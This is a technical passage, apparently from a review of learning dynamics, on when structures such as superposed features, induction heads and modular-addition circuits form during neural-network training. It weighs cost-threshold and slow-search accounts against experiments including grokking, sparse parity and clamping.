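| Strength η in the data | Threshold γ, one hidden layer | Threshold γ, two hidden layers | Learned strength at the jump, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

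For the same data at γ = 0.2, the best network with one hidden layer contains all three features, while the best network with two hidden layers contains only the strongest.

### Room as the price

Weight decay is not the only possible price. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network in which the price is room. The input is a list of features, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list x into a smaller number of hidden dimensions and then reconstruct it:

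x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that the network assigns to feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature. If the ReLU is left out, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The sum on the left falls when the network represents a feature, which is the benefit. The sum on the right rises when two directions overlap, because each feature then disturbs the reconstruction of the other. Elhage and colleagues call this cost interference. Without the ReLU, the benefit of representing more features than there are dimensions never exceeds the cost. With it, two features can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. When only one of them is present, the other receives a negative signal, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct answer.

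The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension, and the threshold takes only a few lines to work out. Let q be the probability that a feature is present. The first feature has importance 1 and the extra one has importance I, which is at most 1. If the network ignores the extra feature and always guesses its average value, the expected loss is I(q/3 − q²/4). If it stores the two features in opposite directions with no offset, errors arise only when both are present, and the expected loss is (1 + I)q²/6. Storing both is better when

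q < 4I/(2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should share the dimension if each is present less than 57% of the time. If the extra feature is only a tenth as important, the limit is 16%. As both features become rarer, the benefit of storing the extra one falls roughly in proportion to their frequency, q, but interference falls with q², so rare features can share a dimension more easily.

Elhage and colleagues plotted this as a phase diagram, with the importance of the extra feature on one axis (from 0.1 to 10) and how often the features occur on the other (from always to 1% of the time). They trained ten networks at each point. When the features are common, the network gives the dimension to the more important one and does not represent the other, which produces two regions depending on which feature is more important. When the features are rare, they share the dimension, and equally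 important features still share it at some frequencies where unequal ones do not. The formulas and the trained networks gave similar maps, and the best solution changes abruptly at the borders between regions.

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues varied the benefit of one feature while keeping the network size fixed. Five equal features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. As one feature became rarer, the pentagon deformed smoothly at first. Once that feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best arrangement switched to two opposed pairs, with the rare feature left out. We would expect this if a network represents a feature only when its benefit justifies the space it takes up.

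It is less certain that the geometry matters outside the toy model. Elhage and colleagues thought some of it was probably peculiar to their set-up.

### Precision as the price

A structure can also require precision, in that it works only if many parameters have the right values. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, expresses this as a formula. It describes Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible parameter settings, giving more to those that were plausible in advance and fit the data well. A structure corresponds to a region of parameter space. The region's total probability depends on how well its best point fits the data and on how much of the region fits nearly as well.

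The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of that total, apart from a constant shared by all regions, so lower is better. For n samples it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss at the region's best point and λ is its effective complexity, or learning coefficient. Roughly speaking, a parameter that must have one exact value adds ½ to λ, and a parameter whose value makes no difference adds nothing. In classical statistical models all d parameters count, so λ is d/2. In neural networks, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, whole curves or surfaces of parameter settings can compute the same function, and λ is then smaller than d/2.

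Suppose a structure lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 5. Bayesian learning prefers the region with the structure once

0.01n > 5 ln n,

which holds from about n = 4,170. With fewer samples, the extra precision isn't worth the better fit. A structure with half the benefit and the same complexity has to wait until about n = 9,120. The benefit grows in proportion to n and the price only with its logarithm, so any structure that really improves prediction will win eventually.

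Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on the toy model with six features and two hidden dimensions, in the limit where only one feature is present at a time. The important solutions are again regular polygons. They calculated that the pentagon, which leaves one feature out, has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, while the hexagon, which stores all six, has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher because it fixes three more parameters, two weights and an offset, and each adds ½.

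From these numbers alone, the hexagon should take over at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for each polygon, which depends on things like the volume of its region, and predicted a switch at about 600. When they drew samples from the Bayesian distribution for datasets of different sizes, the switch came between 600 and 700. This is good evidence for the theory, because they had calculated the complexity penalty from the geometry instead of fitting it to the result. However, the short formula is rough at small n. Leaving out the constants moves the threshold by about a quarter, so the figure of 4,170 deserves the same caution.

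Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of reducing the loss step by step on small batches of data. They started near a four-sided solution. The loss stayed level for long periods separated by sudden drops, and these plateaus matched the known polygons and their variants. At each drop in loss, the estimated λ rose. They call this pattern opposing staircases, and propose that a Bayesian transition underlies every transition seen in training.

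This is weaker evidence for the cost account than the Bayesian experiment. Gradient descent leaves a plateau when it finds a direction that lowers the loss, and its objective here has no term for complexity. A process that starts from simple solutions and adds parts whenever they reduce the loss would also produce opposing staircases of falling loss and rising complexity, even without any trade-off between the two.

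### Why cost thresholds look like scale thresholds

In the free-energy example, the structure and the network stay the same as data accumulate, but the penalty per sample, 5 ln n/n, falls from about 0.035 at 1,000 samples to 0.0046 at 10,000. The benefit stays at 0.01. A researcher who trained on more and more data would see the structure appear at a few thousand samples, and could easily conclude that scale had produced it.

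*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) derives thresholds of this kind for the best possible learner. When the data come from a network with a single layer of features, the first feature appears once the amount of data, n, is on the order of d/v², where d is the number of inputs and v is that feature's weight in the output. A feature with half the weight therefore needs about four times as much data. With two layers of features, the learner learns nothing below a critical amount of data, then acquires many features at once.

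More data weakens the penalty on weight size if developers fix that penalty relative to the total loss over all n examples, as a Bayesian prior on the weights does. The effective γ is then a constant divided by n. With a constant of 100, the three-weight chain passes its threshold at about 252 examples. If developers instead fix the penalty relative to the average loss, as in the objective J, more examples do not change the threshold.

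An early analysis, *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, found a data threshold even for a single neuron. A solution with small weights and low error on new examples first appears when a scaled measure of the amount of data reaches 12, but it becomes the best solution only at about 15. With strong enough weight decay, the transition disappears.

Extra parameters can also lower the cost of structure if that cost comes from a limited number of hidden dimensions. In the toy model without the ReLU, a network with five hidden dimensions stores the five most important features, and a network with six also stores the sixth, although that feature's importance and frequency are the same. With the ReLU and 400 equally important features, doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubles the number of features that the network learns. But when the cost comes from weight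 size, as in Ziyin and Ueda's networks with one hidden layer, extra parameters do not change the threshold. A cost threshold therefore need not depend on every kind of scale, and the kind it depends on is a clue to what the cost is.

Thresholds can also be hard to see in a network with many features. Suppose the kth feature of a dataset has strength 1/k². A network with one hidden layer learns the features stronger than γ, and there are roughly 1/√γ of these. If γ falls as 1/n, where n is the amount of data, the network learns ten times as many features from 100 times as much data. Each feature has a sharp threshold, but the number of features learned follows a smooth, sublinear power law, like the growth in the number of Rosetta Neurons.

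The cost account and the by-product account both predict that structure appears with scale. They differ on whether the onset should move when the benefit or the cost changes, as it did from 4,170 to 9,120 samples when the benefit halved. This test is fair only if someone measures the benefit and the cost independently. Otherwise the cost account can explain any onset after the fact by assuming that whatever formed was worth its cost.

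### Preferred solutions that training does not reach

All the thresholds above concern the best solution, or the region that Bayesian learning favours. Actual training starts somewhere and moves mostly downhill. In the three-weight chain, the do-nothing solution remains a local minimum at every positive γ, because near zero the penalty always outweighs the benefit. If the three weights start out equal at some positive value w, and s = 1, gradient descent makes them grow only when

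w(1 − w³) > γ.

At γ = 0.3, the objective is about 0.40 with the connection and 0.50 without it. Weights that start at 0.4 grow until the connection works, but weights that start at 0.2 shrink to zero. Runs that start with weights of 0.3 form the structure only when γ is below about 0.29, and runs that start at 0.01 form it only when γ is below about 0.01. A structure already in place survives until γ reaches 0.472. None of these transitions occurs at the cost threshold, which is still 0.397.

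(The two-weight chain has no such trap. When γ is below s, any small positive start grows, although it grows slowly near the threshold.)

Ziyin and Ueda saw the same thing in networks with two hidden layers. Over a wide range of weight decay, starting weights with spreads of 0.3 and 0.01 led to different solutions, so one of the two runs must have ended in the worse solution. The larger spread made learning more likely. When they started a network at zero and added noise to the training steps, the loss rose slowly before it fell steeply, as if the network had to cross a barrier first.

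In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied the trap directly, using a linear network with two hidden layers and two features to learn. They took networks that had learned only one feature, or neither, and trained them at a weight decay for which having both was best. The networks stayed stuck for a long time and then escaped abruptly. The escape was caused by the randomness of SGD, which grows with the step size η and shrinks with the batch size B. The logarithm of the waiting time rose linearly with B/η, which they varied through the step size, as theory predicts for escapes driven by noise. They propose this as a mechanism for grokking. However, a network that started from ordinary random weights learned both features quickly, so the experiment shows that training can get stuck this way, but not that it often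 does.

The toy model of superposition is a less artificial example. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent does not easily move from one geometric arrangement to another. They had to fit each network several times and keep the fit with the lowest loss to get clean results with two hidden dimensions.

Bayesian learning comes to prefer the hexagon at about 600 examples, and the theory predicted this preference correctly. In one set of training runs, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples. Several other polygon transitions occurred, but the researchers had not observed the one from pentagon to hexagon in any training run. They suggest that it may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

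*Math for AI safety* calls it "a central open question" whether singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and its link to the stages of SGD training as a conjecture. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points to growing empirical evidence that the theory carries over, but notes that in practice training is a local search on a fixed sample, not Bayesian updating.

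If barriers do matter in ordinary training, batch size should affect when a structure appears and, in some runs, whether it appears at all. The cost-threshold account alone gives no reason to expect this, because the objective contains only the average loss and the penalty, so batch size does not change the best solution.

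## Theory in which structure is slow to be found

Without weight decay, the three-weight chain no longer gets trapped near zero, but it can still be slow to learn. Gradient descent can leave a useful structure unformed for most of a training run and then build it quickly, even when the objective does not penalize that structure.

### Plateaus without a penalty

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a simple case exactly. They took a linear network with one hidden layer and trained it to reduce squared error, with no weight penalty. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights are suitably arranged, each feature of the data behaves like the chain of two weights with γ set to zero. Call the two weights a and b, the strength of the feature in the data s, and the strength the network has learned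 so far u = ab. With small training steps, the weights change at the rates

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight, so when both are small, both grow slowly. If they start out equal, the two equations combine into

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is small and slow at the end because little error remains. In between it is fast, which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from u₀, the feature is half learned at

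t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

From u₀ = 0.001, a feature with s = 1 is half learned at 3.5τ and one with s = 0.25 at 11τ. Both reduce the loss from the first step, and neither has to pass a cost threshold. The weaker feature is learned later only because learning it removes less error, so its gradient is smaller.

A network that learns both has a loss of ½(1 − u₁)² + ½(0.25 − u₂)². The loss starts at 0.53, drops to about 0.03 around 3.5τ, stays nearly level, and then drops to zero around 11τ. Smaller starting weights also make a drop look more sudden, because they lengthen the wait before it. For s = 1, the climb from 10% to 90% of full strength takes 2.2τ wherever training starts, but the wait before that climb is 2.4τ from u₀ = 0.001 and 5.8τ from u₀ = 0.000001.

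On each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. In these linear networks every local minimum is a global minimum, so training can stall only near saddles. Training from small weights tends to move from one saddle to the next and add a feature each time, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle learning. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) cites proofs of this pattern for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks trained on specific data. No proof yet covers the whole course of training in deeper networks. Saxe and colleagues saw similar curves in a network with tanh neurons, but they expected the resemblance to depend on the task.

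A penalty can also change the speed of learning without creating a threshold. With weight decay γ, the two-weight equation becomes τ du/dt = 2u(s − γ − u). Setting γ to 0.1 delays the weaker feature from 11τ to about 17τ, although the feature's benefit exceeds the penalty at both settings. A shift in onset after a change in weight decay therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the structure formed only once its benefit exceeded the penalty. Stronger evidence would be a penalty above which the structure never forms, however long training lasts and whatever the initial weights.

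### When no part helps alone

In Saxe and colleagues' network, a slightly stronger connection is always slightly better. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parity, a task where this is not the case. The input is a string of n random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in k particular positions is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions matter.

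If three positions matter and the network has found two of them, the parity of those two bits matches the label exactly half the time, because the third bit is as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged. Two correct positions therefore predict the label no better than none.

With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three. In principle, very few examples are enough to identify the right one, because a given wrong set has only about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the labels of 20 examples. The hard part is the computation. If the labels contain some noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of bits and k is the number of positions in the set. The search time therefore grows at least exponentially with k.

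Barak and colleagues trained networks of many designs, from single neurons to small transformers, on strings of up to 30 bits with up to four relevant positions. The networks could solve these problems in at most 100,000 steps. In almost all designs, the error stayed flat for a long time, then fell rapidly.

Several of their observations contradict the idea that this is random guessing that eventually gets lucky, although it looks that way. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but they saw no such early success in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when the training examples differed. Wider networks learned faster only up to a point, whereas more independent guesses would have kept shortening the wait.

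Instead, the networks had a faint signal in the gradient. Whether a neuron is active depends a little on every bit, so the slopes for the relevant positions differ slightly from the others. In one case that Barak and colleagues worked out, the difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples, or on the order of 125,000 for four positions out of 50. Training accumulates this signal over many steps, and the relevant weights grow steadily while the loss barely changes. Barak and colleagues also proved that, for an idealised network with at least three relevant positions and large n, the error stays at 49% or more for almost all the time before the network succeeds.

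*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern on less artificial problems, where networks trained on fresh data built up internal features gradually and then mastered the whole task suddenly. A search can therefore be slow without depending on luck, and in such cases researchers could anticipate the jump by taking measurements inside the network.

### Many sudden skills, one smooth curve

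A smooth average loss can hide many sudden improvements, but that alone doesn't explain why the loss follows a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what networks learn comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a network either has it or doesn't. Some are useful far more often than others. Michaud and colleagues assume that the kth most common one helps on a share of predictions

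p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)), with α > 0.

If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, a network with the n most common quanta still pays for all the rest. Their combined frequency is roughly proportional to n^(−α), so

L − L∞ ∝ n^(−α),

where L∞ is the loss that would remain if the network had them all. This is a smooth power law, although every term in it is a jump. With α = 0.4, a network with ten times as many quanta has about 2.5 times less excess loss. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, those additional quanta take about 25 times as many training steps.

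Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 sparse parity tasks at once. Each task depended on three of 100 bits, extra input bits indicated which task to solve, and task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed level and then fell, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss roughly followed the predicted power law. The same happened when they widened the network or added training examples.

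The derivation doesn't depend on why each quantum appears when it does. For parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same capacity, so a larger network can hold more of them, which is close to the cost account. For training steps, they assume that rarer quanta take longer to learn, which is the search account. Both assumptions give smooth curves and predict that common skills come first, because a common skill reduces the average loss more and produces a steeper slope.

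Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, connected the quanta to the equations of training. Their model already contains the answer to every parity task and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. It does so through a product of two parameters per task, so each skill follows Saxe and colleagues' equation at a rate proportional to its frequency p:

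τ du/dt = 2pu(s − u).

With one parameter per skill in place of two, there would be no plateau. The suddenness comes from the product.

Nam and colleagues fitted one number to an ordinary two-layer network learning a single skill, then used it to predict when a network with five skills would learn each of them. With α = 0.6, the second skill appears about a third as often as the first and should take three times as long to learn, while the fifth should take about 13 times as long as the first. The predictions matched well, and a small transformer gave an equivalent result for training time. The fitted number represents the time a real network needs to discover the right bits, so the model explains the relative timing of the skills better than it explains how the network discovers those bits.

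The time prediction is less accurate outside parity. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model accurately predicts how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next, but doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling either. If skills depend on one another in this way, a skill's frequency alone isn't enough to predict when it will form.

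Evidence that language models learn in quanta is weaker still. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. They may be right, but with enough quanta per token the hypothesis can fit almost any curve. They also measured capability, not structure. More recently, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes a study that split language-model loss by groups of examples and found sudden drops that the average had hidden.

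### Dong's missing parts

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) applies the idea of joint search to circuits in transformers. It is an unreplicated preprint by a single independent researcher, and many of its experiments have only a few runs. The paper compares circuit formation to the way crystals start to grow. In its account, the last parts of a circuit must form together by chance, and the partial circuit provides no benefit until they do. If each missing part makes this event less likely by the same factor, the expected wait grows as e^(βM), where M is the number of missing parts and β measures how much each one lengthens the wait.

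Parts already in place should therefore not affect the wait. Dong tested this by training small two-layer transformers on some of the relevant positions in a parity task, one at a time, and then on the full task. With three parts missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. For networks that started with no parts, the wait rose about thirteenfold over the range of circuit sizes.

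This fits the prediction only loosely. There were 8 to 16 seeds per combination, and the uncertainty ranges for those three medians all include 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so total size could still have a moderate effect. The networks also needed reminder examples to keep the parts they had, and these examples interfered with learning in some runs. When Dong chose the cleanest procedure for each combination separately, medians that should have been equal differed by up to a factor of 1.86 where few parts were missing.

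The parity task gives no partial credit by design, so the grid of missing parts can't show whether circuits in real language models behave the same way. To test this, Dong removed attention heads from Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at five points in training, and measured seven capabilities such as copying and subject-verb agreement. In 32 cases, the capability was present and at least two heads were individually necessary for it. Removing one of those heads left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random other head left all of it. If the necessary heads contributed equally, between 50% and 83% would have remained, depending on the case, but all 32 cases fell below their predicted share. Of these, 22 also met a stricter criterion that Dong had set in advance.

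The result is less informative than it sounds. Dong counts a head as a part only if removing it destroys the capability, so a large loss is nearly guaranteed in the selected cases. The 32 cases also include the same models and capabilities at neighbouring points in training, so they are not independent. Even a perfect result would show only that the finished circuit needs all its parts, and a half-built circuit might still have been useful for something else. Dong accepts that individually useful parts form early, and limits the claim about joint search to the final step.

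Dong's estimates imply that this final step is fairly easy in language models. In Pythia, β is about 0.23, so one more part multiplies the wait by only about 1.26, compared with at least 11 in the parity task. Dong concludes that real circuits do not form by blind search through combinations.

The small factor also makes timing easier to predict. Heads that look at the previous token appeared first, and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, appeared at about 1.24 times that training step. Dong fitted this ratio to five Pythia models and used it to predict when induction heads would appear in six others, with a median error of 5%. Five of those six were variants trained on a deduplicated version of the same text, so the test was not very demanding. The result is compatible with the large differences between seeds that Baherwani and colleagues found, because a seed that delays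 the previous-token heads may also delay the induction heads.

### Chance and a shortcut

Dong's rate law assumes that, before the circuit forms, training noise mixes the weights so thoroughly that the chance of success at each step no longer depends on earlier steps. Dong acknowledges that nobody has proved this for transformers. If it holds, waiting times should vary widely between seeds, following the same pattern as waiting times for radioactive decay. With 60 seeds per setting, Dong found nearly identical waiting times on easy tasks and a spread close to this pattern on hard ones.

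This contrasts with the steady hidden progress that Barak and colleagues reported. Dong suggests that both can happen, because large batches of examples reveal the weak signal in the gradient and small batches hide it in noise. That may be right, but Barak and colleagues found that starting weights mattered much more than the choice of examples even with batches of 128, only twice the size of Dong's.

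The measurements of waiting times come from a task that didn't work as intended. The networks were supposed to add up the previous K tokens, where K is the number of parts. But when two neighbouring positions both followed this rule, a network could subtract one sum from the other and get the answer from just two earlier tokens, whatever K was. Dong noticed that waits were shorter at K = 4 than at K = 3 and eventually traced this to the shortcut, which the networks used whenever K was 3 or more. The preprint withdraws those results as measurements of how much an extra part adds to the wait. It keeps them as evidence that waits are random when formation is difficult, without a claim about how many parts were involved.

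### A floor in the training data

Dong also trained Pythia models further on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, which make an induction circuit useful. In the 70-million-parameter model, none of 12 runs formed the circuit when repeated passages made up 26% of the data or less, while four of five formed it at 28%. In a separate experiment, Dong raised the share above this minimum at a chosen step, and all ten runs then formed the circuit. Larger batches didn't help below the minimum. At 20%, the circuit failed to form even when the model was trained on eight times as many tokens.

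The minimum share of repeated passages needed for the circuit to form fell from about 27% at 70 million parameters to about 17% at 410 million. We would therefore expect the larger model, but not the smaller one, to form the circuit on a mixture with 22% repeated passages. A threshold in the data could then be mistaken for an effect of scale.

A further experiment on the parity task suggests that slow search does not explain the floor. Dong let circuits form with the task at 25% of the data and then reduced its share. All eight circuits survived at 2%, five at 0.5%, two at 0.1% and none at zero. The circuits had already been found, so their disappearance can't be a failure of search. A floor also appeared only when the rest of the data contained more competing skills than the network had attention heads. There was no floor when the rest was random tokens or one easy skill. Dong describes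 this as a competition between rates of growth and decay rather than an allocation of capacity. In the terms of the cost account, though, it looks much like a cost, since the circuit needs attention heads that other skills would use.

The 12 failures in Pythia came from runs of limited length, so they don't prove the circuit could never form. In the parity task near its floor, some runs took 3,800 to 6,900 steps and others took 83,000 to 159,000. Dong predicts that much longer runs of the language models would also show circuits that appear briefly and dissolve.

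Better evidence for the search account comes from varying a network's early training while keeping the later data the same. Dong trained the 70-million-parameter model on plain text for different lengths of time, then switched to the mixture with repeated passages. With no plain text first, the circuit took about 500 steps to form. After 600 steps of plain text it took about 1,100, and after 3,600 it did not form in 4,400 further steps. During the wait, attention heads became more fixed in particular patterns, while the validation loss kept falling smoothly.

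Dong then reset some of the weights to random values in models that had lost the ability to form the circuit. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored the ability in all six runs. Resetting the weights that determine what the heads pass on restored it in none of six, the same as no reset. The architecture and the data after the switch were the same in all these runs, so the best available solution was the same too, and whether training reached it depended on the weights it started from.

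## Observing single training runs

Researchers can follow a structure as it forms by saving a network's weights at many points in a run and measuring the structure in each copy. They have to know what to measure, so much of this work concerns two structures they understand in detail, the induction head and a small circuit for modular addition.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, and the network has to predict what comes next. Since B followed A before, B is a good guess. An attention head computes three lists of numbers at each position, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and carries forward a mixture of the values in those proportions. The guess takes two heads in different layers:

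1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now also holds the information that A came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final A. This query matches the key at B's position, because that key contains the information about A.
3. The induction head copies B from that position to the output, which makes B more probable as the next token.

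The key at B's position must already contain information about A, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the repeat, the head has to attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and make that token more probable. A memorised table of common word pairs would not help, because the tokens are random.

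The match also has to be strong. If there are 500 earlier positions and the right one has a score that is higher than all the others by s, its share of the attention is

e^s / (e^s + 499).

The attention weight is 4% for a score of s = 3, 45% for s = 6 and 94% for s = 9. A score that grows steadily during training can therefore produce a fairly abrupt rise in attention.

### What happened when induction heads formed

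Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, since a model that uses the preceding text well predicts later tokens better. This difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

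Induction heads formed in the same window. The average loss also showed a small bump, the only place where its decline sped up instead of slowing down. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with it. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. In models with two or more layers, the final advantage from in-context learning was about the same across many parameter counts.

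The changes in loss on single tokens are what a circuit that repeats earlier sequences would produce. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursley" after it had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

Timing alone can't establish that induction heads cause in-context learning. For the large models, Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints per run. They also suggest that models may be learning to combine layers in general at this point, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once. In small models, they tested the connection by removing heads. In those with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

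They also changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

k′_j = σk_j + (1 − σ)k_{j−1}

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the circuit produces the ability. It is weaker evidence about why the circuit forms when it does, because the change both lowers the circuit's cost and leaves the network fewer parts to find.

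### Grokking

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies grokking, the late jump in accuracy on unseen examples. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all its training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%. The same happened with five different random seeds.

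They then worked out how the trained network adds. Imagine a clock with 113 hours. The network turns a and b into the angles x = w_k a and y = w_k b, where w_k = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sines and cosines of these angles and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For each possible answer c, it then computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

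One frequency is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If their scores are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4, because it scores high at some frequencies and low at others.

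Removing these five key frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues therefore made two measurements during training. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies, so it measures how well the general circuit works alone. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies, which leaves mostly what the network has memorised.

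Both measures changed continuously before the jump in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues divide the run into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised part. The jump came during cleanup, after the general circuit had formed. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised part adds noise to the output on new pairs, and accuracy rises when the general circuit becomes strong enough to compete with it.

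This also helps explain why many questions would go from wrong to right together, which the comparisons of model sizes left open. Here every answer depends on the same circuit and is affected by noise from the same source, so a gradual change in the balance between the circuit and the noise can correct thousands of answers within a short time.

Nanda and colleagues could see the gradual growth because they had learned from the trained network which frequencies to look for. Someone watching the run live would not have known this. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of such frequencies in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights largely determine which part of a network ends up solving the task.

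### Training with some of the parts supplied

Measurements at training checkpoints show which changes happen together, but not which ones the others depend on. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated this for the induction circuit in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced the output of a chosen part of the circuit with what that part would produce if it worked perfectly, and observed how the rest formed.

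A network with three scalar weights, a, b and c, illustrates what clamping can reveal. Suppose its output is the product abc, its target is 1, and there is no weight penalty. All three weights start at 0.01, and the unit of time is the inverse of the learning rate. The table gives the time until the product reaches one half.

| Weights fixed at 1 from the start | Weights still to learn | Time to reach one half |
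|---|---|---|
| None | Three | about 99 |
| One | Two | 4.6 |
| Two | One | 0.7 |

When only one weight is left to learn, it grows at a rate of 1 − a, so it grows fastest at the start, with no plateau. Singh and colleagues applied the same test to the real circuit. If the loss falls smoothly once everything else is in place, the remaining part probably has no hidden sub-parts that depend on each other to form.

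Their networks were transformers with two layers of attention heads. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each with a label, followed by one of the characters again, and the network had to give its label. The program reassigned the five labels at random for every sequence, so memorising which label went with which character didn't help. The networks reached a plateau at 50% accuracy, where they gave equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

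Singh and colleagues clamped several parts of the circuit:

- When they supplied only the previous-token head's attention pattern, the plateau and the drop looked much as before.
- When they supplied everything in the earlier layer, the drop remained but took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.
- When they supplied all the machinery for finding the right position, so that the network had to learn only to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly from the start.
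- When they supplied the copying instead, there was a short plateau and then a drop that took about 50,000 steps.
- When they supplied both the earlier layer and the copying, the fall became much smoother again.

They conclude that three components interact to produce the drop in loss: the previous-token layer, the matching of queries to keys, and copying. Each develops fairly smoothly when the other two are present. Copying can delay the whole circuit, although earlier researchers had mostly concentrated on matching and assumed that copying was easy. More labels made copying harder to learn and left matching about as easy as before, while more kinds of character made matching harder and left copying about as easy. Both changes delayed the drop, so someone who saw only the overall loss could not have told them apart.

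These results support the search account more than a single uninterrupted run does, because supplying some parts made the rest form much faster while the data and network size stayed the same. But supplying a part also removes its cost, as in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment with attention patterns, so clamping doesn't fully separate the difficulty of finding a part from its cost.

The later layer had eight heads, and many of them became induction heads. The extra heads look redundant in the trained network, where accuracy was about 98% both with the strongest head removed and with the strongest head alone. They seem to have helped while the circuit was forming, because when Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one of the eight heads active, it still solved the task but took longer. A structure that looks redundant in a finished network may therefore still have formed because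 it reduced the loss.

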